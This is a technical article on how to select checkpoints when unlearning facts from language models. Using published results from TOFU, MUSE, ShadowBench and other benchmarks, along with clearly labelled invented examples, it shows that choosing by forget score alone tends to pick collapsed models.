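| Gradient conflict | Retain set | Two separate gradients at every step; in the image runs, about 12% more time than gradient difference |
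| Limit on the retain loss | Retain set | Almost none with an ordinary retain term |
| Joint convergence | Prompts that contain the answers, and the utility questions | The full 20 epochs, plus up to 8,000 judged answers on TOFU's 5% task |
| Margin target | A retrained model | One pass over the forget set at each check, without generating text |

The retrained model is the hardest item to obtain, since anyone who has one could deploy it instead of unlearning. Outside a benchmark, comparing with unseen text is usually the only practical way to set a target above zero.

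### A worked example

The following run is invented. The first three score columns show the metrics that Peng and colleagues use, and the last shows the share of forget-set answers that a reader would call coherent.

| Checkpoint | Correct without help | Correct with help | Utility | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 99% |
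| 2 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 31% |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 28% |

Checkpoint 5 is the first to reach the lowest score without help, 0.02. Among the checkpoints from there on, it also has the best score with help (0.22) and the best utility (0.58), so the criterion selects it, even though more than two thirds of its answers are incoherent. If "best" means the best value in the whole run, the score with help must match 0.96 and no checkpoint qualifies, but the published result for RMU fits the first reading better. A fixed threshold of 0.05 on the score without help would also select checkpoint 5. Checking utility would not reveal the mistake, because it stays within 0.04 of its original value throughout the run.

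The same measurements work better with reference points from outside the run. Suppose that a model without the forget-set knowledge would answer 15% of the questions correctly by guessing. The rule could then be to stop at the first checkpoint that scores 0.15 or less without help, provided that

- the score with help is no more than 0.10 below its original value;
- utility is no more than 0.05 below its original value;
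- at least 95% of the forget-set answers are coherent.

Checkpoint 3 meets all four conditions. The rule doesn't depend on later checkpoints, so the run could end at checkpoint 3 and save half the training. The exact limits are a matter of judgment and depend on the run's purpose. For example, the coherence condition might be looser for a model that only has to block harmful answers.

If a model breaks one of the limits before it has forgotten enough, training it longer is unlikely to help. The run has probably produced no usable checkpoint, and the remedy is a lower learning rate, a stronger retain term or a different loss.

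A single bad measurement is weaker evidence than two in a row, since utility can drop almost to zero after one deletion request and partly recover after the next. Waiting for a second reading avoids stopping because of a temporary dip, but a model can break down within ten steps. It is safer to keep the last checkpoint that met every limit, continue for one or two more checks, and return to that checkpoint if the scores do not recover.

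## What happens when the checkpoint is chosen by forget score alone

The simplest selection rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest score on the forget set. It needs no retain data or retrained model. But most forget scores measure how closely an answer matches the correct one, and broken text matches less closely than almost any sentence a working model would write, so the rule can favor a checkpoint that produces broken text.

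*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a 1B Llama model on TOFU's 10% task. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always" to the end of its output. Its answer probability, ROUGE and truth ratio (inverted, so that a low value means forgetting) were all 0.00. After NPO, the model correctly answered that another author mainly writes in English, and scored 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34 on the same metrics. Both runs had failed, but choosing the lowest score would select the gradient ascent model, which could no longer write. It would also select that model over a retrained one, which scores 0.10 on probability and 0.37 on ROUGE in *Cascade*.

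### Why the lowest score tends to belong to a broken model

Suppose a share $c$ of the answers to forget-set questions is coherent, and a share $k$ of those coherent answers contains the fact. If incoherent answers never contain it, the share of all answers that reveal the fact is

$$S = c\,k.$$

For a retrained model, $c$ is close to 1 and $k$ is the rate of lucky guesses, say 0.15, so $S$ is about 0.15. A damaged model with $c=0.3$ and $k=0.4$ gets 0.12. This score is better even though the damaged model retains far more knowledge, because much of its output is gibberish. Loss of knowledge alone cannot push the score well below the guessing rate, so a model that scores there must be avoiding the right answer, refusing, or failing to write coherent text.

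A forget score based on answer probability also doesn't show how the model lowered that probability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that a model can do this by moving probability to a few alternatives, by spreading it widely, or by getting worse at predicting text in general.

Combining several such scores does not help if they all improve when the text breaks. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) defines forget efficacy as one minus the average of ROUGE, answer probability and a similarity score, and treats 1 as the ideal. Based on *Cascade*'s figures, a retrained TOFU model could reach at most 0.84, even if its answers had no similarity to the correct ones, while gibberish can get close to 1. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* also reports output diversity, but not as part of the forget score.

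*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) measures forgetting of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity, and measures utility with MMLU. Each question has four options, so a model that lacks the knowledge scores about 25%, but so does a model too damaged to read the question. When several checkpoints score near 25%, which one scores lowest is a matter of chance. A drop in the MMLU score would reveal the damage, but a rule that uses only the forget score ignores MMLU.

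According to *Position* (2026), the most common sign of success in recent evaluations of language model unlearning is failure to give the correct answer. The paper argues that this favors methods that merely block responses, especially when nobody compares the result with a retrained model.

Li and colleagues had a language model rate answers for naturalness and, separately, for how much they differ from the original. Both ratings are necessary because an answer that only repeats the word "always" differs from the original as much as any answer could.

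For some purposes the lowest score is the right choice. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a model towards giving every token equal probability, except on the abilities it should keep. Its test for forgetting reduces to whether the average next-token entropy reaches 5.0, the entropy of an even choice among about 148 tokens. Responses that pass are almost always gibberish, as intended. Fluency on the forget set doesn't matter in such a run, but damage to the abilities the model should keep still does.

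### Scores that compare with a retrained model

A score that measures distance from a retrained model should get worse again when a run goes too far, as TOFU's forget quality does. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference this can make. It compares eight existing methods with several settings of its own method, SGA, which combines gradient ascent with a second loss on harmless text. On TOFU's 1% task with OPT-2.7B, the model with the lowest forget-set ROUGE, 0.02, also had the lowest utility, 0.18, down from 0.51 before unlearning. The two settings with the highest forget quality had a utility of 0.47.

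On the other two models, methods that train on refusals had the lowest ROUGE, and utility stayed close to its original level. Choosing by lowest ROUGE therefore meant picking a badly damaged model in one case out of three.

The comparison with the retrained model has to work in both directions. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* measures how far each metric $m$ has moved from the original model towards the retrained one:

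$$\frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{original}}|},$$

and cuts the result off at 1. In *Cascade*, ROUGE is 0.94 for the original model and 0.37 for the retrained one. A fluent model with a ROUGE of 0.40 gets 0.95 on this scale. Gibberish with a ROUGE of 0 has gone far past the target, to 1.65, but the cut-off turns this into a perfect 1. The paper does report a separate privacy score, in which a positive value suggests over-unlearning.

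Even a two-sided comparison can be misleading if it uses only word overlap. Pang and colleagues also unlearned the first Harry Potter book and measured the gap in overlap scores between the unlearned and retrained models. Two SGA settings on OPT-2.7B had a gap of exactly zero, the best possible result, but their perplexities on Wikipedia text were about $6\times10^{72}$ and $7\times10^{30}$, against 14 for the retrained model. The zero gap may partly reflect how the score was computed, since the retrained model's text should share at least some words with the book. On Llama-2-7B, the setting with the smallest gap also had the highest perplexity of the four SGA settings in the main table, but it was only 29, against 9 for the retrained model.

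### MUSE

In *MUSE*, a benchmark published in 2024, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 7B models unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. They measured how closely the model continues the original text, how well it answers questions about the forget set, and how well it answers questions about the retain set. All three are ROUGE scores out of 100. The fourth is a privacy score based on a membership test, much like the one in *Forgetting Only What Matters*. It should lie between −5 and 5, and in this version a large positive value means over-unlearning. These are results for the news articles:

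| | Epoch chosen | Verbatim text, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Gradient difference | 7 | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| NPO with retain training | 10 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
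| Gradient ascent with KL term | 10 | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
| NPO with KL term | 10 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |

Choosing by the two forget scores alone would select plain gradient ascent or plain NPO, both of which had lost everything the benchmark measures on the retain set. On the Harry Potter books, four methods tied at zero on both forget scores. Two of them also scored zero on retained knowledge, and the other two scored 10.7 and 22.8, down from 66.9 before unlearning.

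The privacy score would not have prevented this choice, even though it measures closeness to a retrained model. On the news articles, gradient ascent, which broke the model, scored closest to the retrained model of all eight methods tested and missed the passing range by 0.2. On the books, plain NPO and plain gradient ascent were again the two closest. This is probably because the membership test compares forget-set text with similar text the model never saw. If the model can no longer predict either, the test shows no difference between them, as it would with a retrained model.

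MUSE selected checkpoints by their knowledge of the retain set, not by forget score. It measured this knowledge after each epoch, stopped training the first time it fell below the retrained model's level, and kept the model from that epoch. If the knowledge never fell that far, MUSE used the model from the tenth epoch. For gradient ascent and NPO, the selected model was the one after the first epoch, so the only earlier model available was the original.

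An epoch on the news articles is about 12 steps, judging by the token counts and the batch size. At a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the learning rates summed over those steps come to about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, three times the total at which gradient ascent peaked on TOFU's 1% task. The zeros are the result of a full epoch at this rate, and a checkpoint from the first few steps might have been usable.

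The published epochs are also hard to reconcile with the rule. The original Harry Potter model scored 66.9 on retained knowledge, below the retrained model's 74.5, so every run should have ended after one epoch, but one ended after four and another after five. On the news articles, the three runs that went to epoch 10 fit the rule only if they stayed at or above 55.0 for nine epochs and then lost about ten points or more in the tenth.

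Lee and colleagues write that all methods reduce utility by between 24.2% and 100%, but their results table shows a wider range. Relative to the retrained model, the two methods with a KL term lost 17% and 18% of utility on the news articles, and a method that subtracts weight changes gained 1.5%, though it had hardly forgotten anything. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO did lose 100%.

Later work still uses these failed runs as baselines. Pang and colleagues take the baseline figures in their table for the news articles from an earlier paper, and gradient ascent and NPO again score zero on all three ROUGE measures. The table counts any nonzero score for retained knowledge as acceptable. SGA passes with 1.95, about 4% of the original 55.2, and another method passes with 0.2. Pang and colleagues conclude that SGA meets all the criteria. Because the utility threshold is so low, the ranking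 depends almost entirely on the forget and privacy scores.

### The ShadowBench grid

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, published enough of their tuning runs to test selection rules. They unlearned facts about Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL term, and NPO with a KL term. The paper lists five learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, but the published grid has only three of them for each combination of model and method. Each run has a checkpoint after each of three epochs, which makes 54 checkpoints.

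Their main forget score is the model's perplexity on the correct forget-set answers, where higher means more forgetting. Utility perplexity is the model's perplexity on general material, where lower is better. Before unlearning, it was 5.0 for Qwen and 4.7 for Llama. The next table shows the checkpoint with the highest forget perplexity in each group of nine, first among all nine and then among only those with a utility perplexity of 100 or less.

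| | Highest forget perplexity | Utility perplexity | Highest after exclusion | Utility perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 128 ($10^{-5}$, epoch 3) | 13.1 | same | 13.1 |
| Qwen, with KL term | 4,472 ($10^{-5}$, epoch 3) | 13.7 | same | 13.7 |
| Qwen, NPO | $1.6\times10^{9}$ ($5\times10^{-5}$, epoch 2) | 2,783 | 10,475 ($2\times10^{-5}$, epoch 3) | 45.0 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | $1.6\times10^{53}$ ($10^{-5}$, epoch 3) | $4.9\times10^{19}$ | $4.8\times10^{10}$ ($5\times10^{-6}$, epoch 2) | 57.6 |
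| Llama, with KL term | $3.0\times10^{52}$ ($10^{-5}$, epoch 3) | 535,000 | $2.8\times10^{22}$ ($5\times10^{-6}$, epoch 3) | 63.7 |
| Llama, NPO | 9,512 ($10^{-5}$, epoch 2) | 77.3 | same | 77.3 |

Without the exclusion, three of the six picks have a utility perplexity above 100. Two of these are Llama models that predict ordinary text worse than a model that gives every token in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Choosing by the lowest forget-set ROUGE instead gives the same two broken Llama models, with a ROUGE of exactly 0. For Qwen with NPO, however, choosing by ROUGE gives one of the two earliest checkpoints at the lowest learning rate, where forget perplexity had barely risen.

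The exclusion removes the worst checkpoints, but those that remain can still be badly damaged. One has a utility perplexity of 57.6, which means that the typical probability of a correct token has fallen from about 0.21 to 0.017. Its perplexity on the retain set has risen from 2.9 to about three million. Choosing the highest forget score within a perplexity limit also tends to select checkpoints closer to that limit, and four of the six selected have perplexities between 45 and 77.

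Maharjan and Liu used a stricter procedure with three steps:

1. Discard checkpoints that still produce Musk's name in answer to direct questions.
2. Discard checkpoints that have collapsed, judged by reading the output for signs such as repeated punctuation and by the limit of 100 on utility perplexity.
3. Of the rest, take the one with the highest forget perplexity.

In four of the six groups, they did not choose the checkpoint with the highest forget perplexity under the limit. They may have rejected some higher-scoring checkpoints after reading the output, but the grid does not record which ones. Their choice of epoch 3 for Llama with NPO is puzzling, because epoch 2 had both a higher forget perplexity and a lower utility perplexity.

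Reading the output does seem to have affected the choice of checkpoint for Qwen with the KL term. They chose epoch 2 and describe epoch 3 as catastrophic collapse. If this is the run at $10^{-5}$, epoch 3 had a utility perplexity of only 13.7, which is far below the limit and barely above epoch 2's 11.6.

Maharjan and Liu's later tests show that the full procedure also accepted damaged models. They asked four-option questions that described a person without naming them, using only questions the original model could answer. After unlearning, the three Llama models answered 35% to 40% of the questions about Musk correctly, but only 37% to 52% of those about people they were supposed to remember. Maharjan and Liu attribute the forgetting in Llama to general destruction of the weights and cite the utility perplexity of 57.5 as evidence, although that value was within their own limit.

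To test for hidden knowledge, they also counted how often a model names Musk in its written reasoning. The Qwen models did so in 90% to 94% of cases. In the run tracked over time, the rate fell only when the model collapsed. A more demanding leakage test therefore does not protect against choosing a broken model, since a model that cannot reason in words also leaks nothing.

### Plotting each method at its best moment

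In their main comparison on TOFU, Zhang and colleagues plot each method's forget quality against its model utility at the epoch where forget quality peaks. For gradient ascent, this peak comes before the worst of the collapse, unlike the lowest ROUGE, and the utility axis shows any utility lost by then.

This choice also helps the weaker method, gradient ascent. Even at its best epoch, its forget score stays below 0.05 on the 5% and 10% tasks, so NPO's better result does not depend on picking a bad epoch for gradient ascent. A second set of curves in the same paper shows the full runs.

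The main plot shows each method's peak as a single point, which leaves out how long the peak lasts. On the 1% task, gradient ascent's peak was brief, while NPO stayed near its best for several epochs. Someone without a retrained model would have little hope of finding gradient ascent's peak but a fair chance of finding NPO's. The plot may also understate how much utility a method can preserve, since another epoch might combine slightly lower forget quality with much higher utility.

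Chance also inflates peaks. If a model were indistinguishable from the retrained one, its forget quality would vary roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, but the highest of ten independent readings would average 0.91. The real effect is smaller because successive epochs are far from independent and Zhang and colleagues averaged over five seeds. Still, a peak near 1 is weaker evidence than the same value at an epoch fixed in advance. Neither axis measures fluency on the forget set, and the paper relies on sample answers for that.

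### How often the rule picks a broken model

No study appears to have directly measured how often choosing by forget score alone selects a degenerate model. The ShadowBench count of three out of six is small, covers a single forget target, and depends on what the grid contains. Only one of the six picks would exceed the limit of 100 if the highest learning rate in each group were left out, and none would if only the first epoch were saved. The rule is harmless if every candidate is sound, but it becomes riskier as the search widens, because a thorough sweep deliberately includes learning rates that are too high.

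Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) come closest to measuring this directly in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They compared twelve methods on up to four models and three benchmarks, and found that methods with similar forget scores can change a model in very different ways. They measured how sensitive the loss is to each weight, before and after unlearning, on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material to keep, and general text. They call a checkpoint "globally destructive" if sensitivity on general text changes at least three quarters as much as it does on the forget set or the related material, whichever changes more.

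This classification doesn't measure fluency. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU falls into the mildest class that still involves a noticeable change to the model. The unlearned model's perplexity did not change on general text, but it rose about a hundredfold on related material the model was meant to keep and about ten thousandfold on the forget set. A count of globally destructive checkpoints would miss a model like this because its damage is confined to one subject.

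Papers that describe how they select checkpoints or settings often consider more than the forget score. *PPU-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, takes the settings with the best forgetting among those that do not collapse or produce garbled output. In its experiments, gradient ascent sometimes collapsed within one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) takes the checkpoint with the highest average of forgetting and utility, and warns that its results may be optimistic because it selects and reports on the same data.

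*H2DF* (2026) gives each forget-set example a target range instead of pushing its score as far as possible. For its short runs on MUSE, it picks the checkpoint where the share of validation examples still below their range is closest to one half. This rule avoids favoring the most extreme checkpoint, but it counts examples that have overshot their range the same as those inside it.

These precautions suggest that researchers know about the problem. They also explain why direct evidence is scarce, since broken checkpoints rarely reach the results tables. Measuring how often the problem occurs would take little more than running a gibberish classifier on every checkpoint of an existing sweep. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) already reports a gibberish rating for forget-set answers, alongside memorization and utility scores.

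## Choosing a usable checkpoint from many runs

A sweep of ten settings with five saved checkpoints each leaves fifty models to choose from. The usual first step is to keep the trade-off frontier, the runs that no other run beats on both forgetting and utility. Models on this frontier are called Pareto-optimal, and Maharjan and Liu use the term for the checkpoints that passed their filter, which required both erasure and an intact model. But the frontier ranges from models that have hardly changed to badly damaged ones, which stay on it as long as no other run forgets as much. Choosing one model requires a further rule, which can be a composite score, a set of limits, or an adjustment to the weights after training.

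### Composite scores

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU's 10% task with a 1B Llama model. They allowed each method 27 tuning trials, although the grids they list hold 27 combinations for NPO and RMU and only 20 for gradient difference. For each method they kept the trial with the highest harmonic mean of two scores:

- The forgetting score is the harmonic mean of four numbers, each subtracted from 1 so that higher means more forgotten: extraction strength, the probability of a paraphrased answer, the truth ratio, and exact memorization (the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct tokens before them).
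- The utility score is the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility and forget-set fluency, which a gibberish classifier measures.

They scale the scores against the model before unlearning. The harmonic mean of $n$ scores is

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{x_n}} \;\le\; n\,\min_i x_i,$$

so a composite of two scores can never exceed twice the lower one. Some invented models show what this does to broken text:

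| Forgetting | Model utility | Fluency | Utility score | Composite | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

An ordinary average barely changes when fluency drops from 0.10 to 0.01, while the composite falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Partial damage lowers the harmonic mean much less. The last row describes a perfectly fluent model that has forgotten as much as the retrained model in this benchmark, which scores 0.31. The over-unlearned model has the higher composite until its fluency drops below about 0.19.

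The learning-rate sweep by Choi and colleagues showed that the classifier also misses repeated "I don't know" answers. Their composite score, which is of the same kind, still fell at high learning rates because the truth-ratio component of the forgetting score got much worse.

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight checkpoints twice, once by forgetting and utility alone and once with a privacy score added. The privacy score measures how closely a checkpoint's results on four membership tests match those of the retrained model.

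| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Composite without privacy | Composite with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
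| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

(AltPO teaches the model plausible false answers. IdkDPO and IdkNLL teach it to say "I don't know".)

Gradient difference falls from first place to last because of over-unlearning. The model was not writing gibberish, since a utility score of 0.79 requires fluency of at least 0.65. But it assigned the forget set such a low probability that the membership tests gave very different results from those for the retrained model.

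The retrained model's ranking is more worrying for anyone who tunes this way. The harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores is 0.47. (The paper prints 0.58 in both tables, which is the value with privacy included.) Six of the eight unlearned models score higher, so a search for the highest composite score without privacy favors other models over the one that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

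Gradient difference's last place in the second ranking also reflects the selection rule as much as the loss. Dorna and colleagues chose every checkpoint with the composite that leaves out privacy, which goes up as gradient difference forgets more. They then ranked the checkpoints with a score that goes down when a model forgets too much. A checkpoint that had forgotten less might have done far better. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, on the same task and model size, gradient difference with AdamW got a privacy score of 0.78, compared with 0.38 for the original model and 1.00 for the retrained one. The two papers scale their scores differently, but Dorna and colleagues' checkpoint scored below even its original model, which had 0.10.

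Other composites measure a distance or a difference. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, use the distance from a perfect result, at which the score on the forget set is 0 and the score on the retain set is 1:

$$DS = 100\sqrt{m_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1-m_{\text{retain}})^2}.$$

On TOFU, the training loss moved steadily in one direction, while this distance (lower is better) first shrank and then grew. The training loss therefore can't be used to decide which checkpoint to keep.

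The distance heavily penalizes a collapsed model, as shown by the extraction strengths that Wang, Han and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task. The original model scores 0.77 on the forget set and 0.83 on data to keep, which gives a distance of 79. NPO scores 0.09 and 0.50, which gives 51. Gradient ascent scores zero on both, and its distance of 100 is worse than that of the original model, which unlearned nothing. However, the distance does not detect damage confined to forget-set answers. A model that writes gibberish there but keeps its 0.83 elsewhere would get 17, better than the 20 for a retrained model with the same 0.83 and a typical forget score of 0.11.

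*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which covers models for images and text, subtracts the average forget-set score from the average retain-set score. Subtraction also rules out a model that scores zero everywhere. But one point on the retain set always offsets one point on the forget set, so a checkpoint that scores 50 on the retain set and 0 on the forget set ties with one that scores 90 and 40.

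### Limits that a checkpoint must meet

With a limit, extra forgetting cannot make up for lost utility. When Dorna and colleagues tested how robust metrics are to relearning and quantization, they excluded unlearned models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, because such models are unusable in practice. They did not apply this limit when ranking methods. Judging by the utility scores in the table above, it would have removed RMU, UNDIAL and gradient difference, including the winner of one ranking and the runner-up of the other. This comparison is rough because those scores include fluency, while the limit covers only model utility.

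Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, show why a limit on the loss of general ability should be a number. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B and chose the settings with the sharpest fall in accuracy on the hazardous questions and "minimal degradation on MMLU", but stated no threshold. For RMU on cybersecurity, the chosen model's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 0.44 to 0.27, but its MMLU score fell from 0.60 to 0.23, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The model they chose for biology, trained at a tenth of the learning rate, still scored 0.40 on MMLU.

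A limit on a multiple-choice test should also allow for guessing. If $A_0$ is the original accuracy and $A$ the accuracy afterwards, the share of real ability that survives on four-option questions is

$$\frac{A-0.25}{A_0-0.25}.$$

If a model's raw score starts at 0.60, a 20% limit on the relative drop allows it to fall to 0.48, which is a loss of about a third of the model's original margin above chance.

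A checkpoint can meet a strict limit on MMLU loss and still lose knowledge close to the forget set. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless expert questions in each field, on topics next to the hazardous ones. After RMU on biology, Zephyr-7B had lost one point on MMLU (0.59 to 0.58), but its accuracy on the neighboring questions had fallen from 0.98 to 0.47. With 100 questions, chance could shift the score by perhaps ten points either way, far less than this drop. For most Zephyr models, the researchers used weights released by the methods' developers, so checkpoints chosen by experienced teams can have this problem too.

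The limits in *H2DF* apply to forgetting instead of damage, and they come from similar texts that the model never saw. For the runs on the MUSE news articles, the lower end $a_i$ of each forget-set text's target range is the median loss per token on those similar texts, and the upper end is the 90th percentile. Let $V_f$ be the forget-set texts used for validation and $s_i(\theta_t)$ the loss on text $i$ at step $t$. The share of texts that are still too familiar is

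$$r_t = \frac{1}{|V_f|}\sum_{i\in V_f}\mathbf{1}\left[s_i(\theta_t)<a_i\right],$$

and the rule selects the saved checkpoint

$$t^* = \arg\min_t\,|r_t-0.5|.$$

The paper calls this a practical heuristic, but one half is a sensible target. By the definition of a median, half of the unseen texts lie below it. Another 40% lie inside the range and 10% above it. Measured on the fixed screen of 200 examples that the paper uses for selection, its own checkpoints looked rather different:

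| Version of the loss | Step | Below range | Inside | Above | Loss on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With upper limit | 40 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 1.60 |
| With upper limit | 50 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% | 1.85 |
| Without upper limit | 40 | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% | 1.79 |
| Without upper limit | 50 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 79.5% | 2.17 |

Within each version, the rule picks step 40, which harms the retain set less than step 50. Across all four rows, it would pick the version without an upper limit at step 40, by a margin of two examples out of 200, even though nearly half of that model's texts have overshot the range. A rule that matched all three shares (50%, 40% and 10%) would not pick that model.

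The rule also selects a checkpoint even when every checkpoint is poor. With one random seed, the best available checkpoint left 93% of the examples below their range. The rule doesn't take utility into account either. In the selected model that the paper evaluates in full, the loss on the retain set had risen from 0.76 to 1.67, so the typical probability of a correct token fell from 0.47 to 0.19.

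### Averaging the weights after training

The mixing step that Wang, Han and colleagues applied before measuring their models can also serve as a way to choose one. They call it calibration. It takes a finished run and scales back the whole change to the weights, since

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{ref}+\alpha\,\theta = \theta_{ref}+\alpha\,(\theta-\theta_{ref}).$$

Let $ES$ be extraction strength and $D_k$ a sample of data to keep. Theirs held 400 examples that took no part in the unlearning run. The calibrated model uses

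$$\alpha^* = \max\left\{\alpha\in[0,1] : ES\big(D_k;(1-\alpha)\theta_{ref}+\alpha\theta\big) > \tau\,ES(D_k;\theta_{ref})\right\},$$

where $\tau$ is the share of retained performance to preserve. As $\alpha$ rises, retained performance falls fairly steadily, so they can find $\alpha^*$ by repeatedly halving the range.

Suppose a model scores 0.83 on data to keep before unlearning, and $\tau$ is 0.90. The mixture must then stay above 0.747. An invented search might go like this:

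| $\alpha$ tried | Extraction strength, data to keep | Result | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | passes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | fails | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.71 | fails | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 0.76 | passes | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 0.594 | 0.74 | fails | 0.5625 to 0.594 |

The search ends with an $\alpha$ of 0.5625. If unlearning had moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0206, the calibrated model would use about 0.0203. The published pseudocode would return 0.594, because it outputs the last value tried even when that value failed. Returning the lower end of the range is safer. This error in the pseudocode may explain why some of the calibrated models fell below their intended minimum.

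Wang, Han and colleagues use calibration to compare methods that damage a model to different degrees. The table shows extraction strengths for gradient ascent and NPO before and after mixing. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Model and task | Gradient ascent before: keep / forget | NPO before: keep / forget | Gradient ascent after: forget | NPO after: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
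| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent always has a better forget score than NPO, because it has destroyed the model. After mixing, each method wins three of the six comparisons. The largest gap is on Llama-2-7B's 5% task, where restoring the model to 90% of its retained performance brought back almost all of the content that gradient ascent had removed (0.70, against 0.77 originally). On paraphrased answers NPO wins five of the six, which suggests that some of gradient ascent's wins came more from suppressing particular wording than from removing knowledge. NPO also had advantages in this comparison, because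 it used a retain term and the researchers had tuned two of its settings.

The result also depends on $\tau$. Wang, Han and colleagues repeated the 5% comparison with $\tau$ at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and write that the ranking of methods stays the same. That holds for Phi-1.5, where gradient ascent is ahead of NPO at all three values, but not for Llama-2-7B. There, gradient ascent leaves less of the forget set than NPO at 0.4 (0.12 against 0.19) and 0.6 (0.16 against 0.28), but far more at 0.9 (0.70 against 0.12). The comparison at 0.4 and 0.6 is uneven, because gradient ascent's mixtures also kept less on other data (0.35 and 0.47, against 0.54 and 0.64 for NPO). Even so, people who tolerate different amounts of damage could draw opposite conclusions from the same two runs.

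Three of the same researchers later turned the idea into a substitute for repeated tuning. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues observe that the best model often lies between several finished runs. One of their procedures starts with the original model and two unlearned ones. It searches along the line from the original to the better unlearned model, keeps the best mixture, and then searches from there towards the other unlearned model. A second procedure averages many candidates, weighting each in proportion to its quality, and drops any that make the average worse.

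Mixtures are appealing because testing one is much faster than training another model. On TOFU's 10% task with a 1B model, an NPO run took 20 minutes, a full evaluation took under 3 minutes, and a test of extraction strength alone took about 3 seconds. One training run therefore takes as long as about 400 of these quick tests. Yang and colleagues report that their framework makes the search for good settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient.

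Mixing may cause more of the forgetting to disappear when the model runs at 4 bits. An $\alpha$ of 0.56 shrinks every weight change by 44%, so fewer weights cross a rounding boundary. A mixture is also a new model, so it needs every test that an ordinary checkpoint needs.

### Which measures may choose a checkpoint

Dorna and colleagues argue that a developer can legitimately keep adjusting an unlearning run until the forget set is erased, because that set is known in advance and is exactly what the developer wants to remove. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, choosing a model by its score on the test data is a mistake, because the score then overstates how well the model will do on new data.

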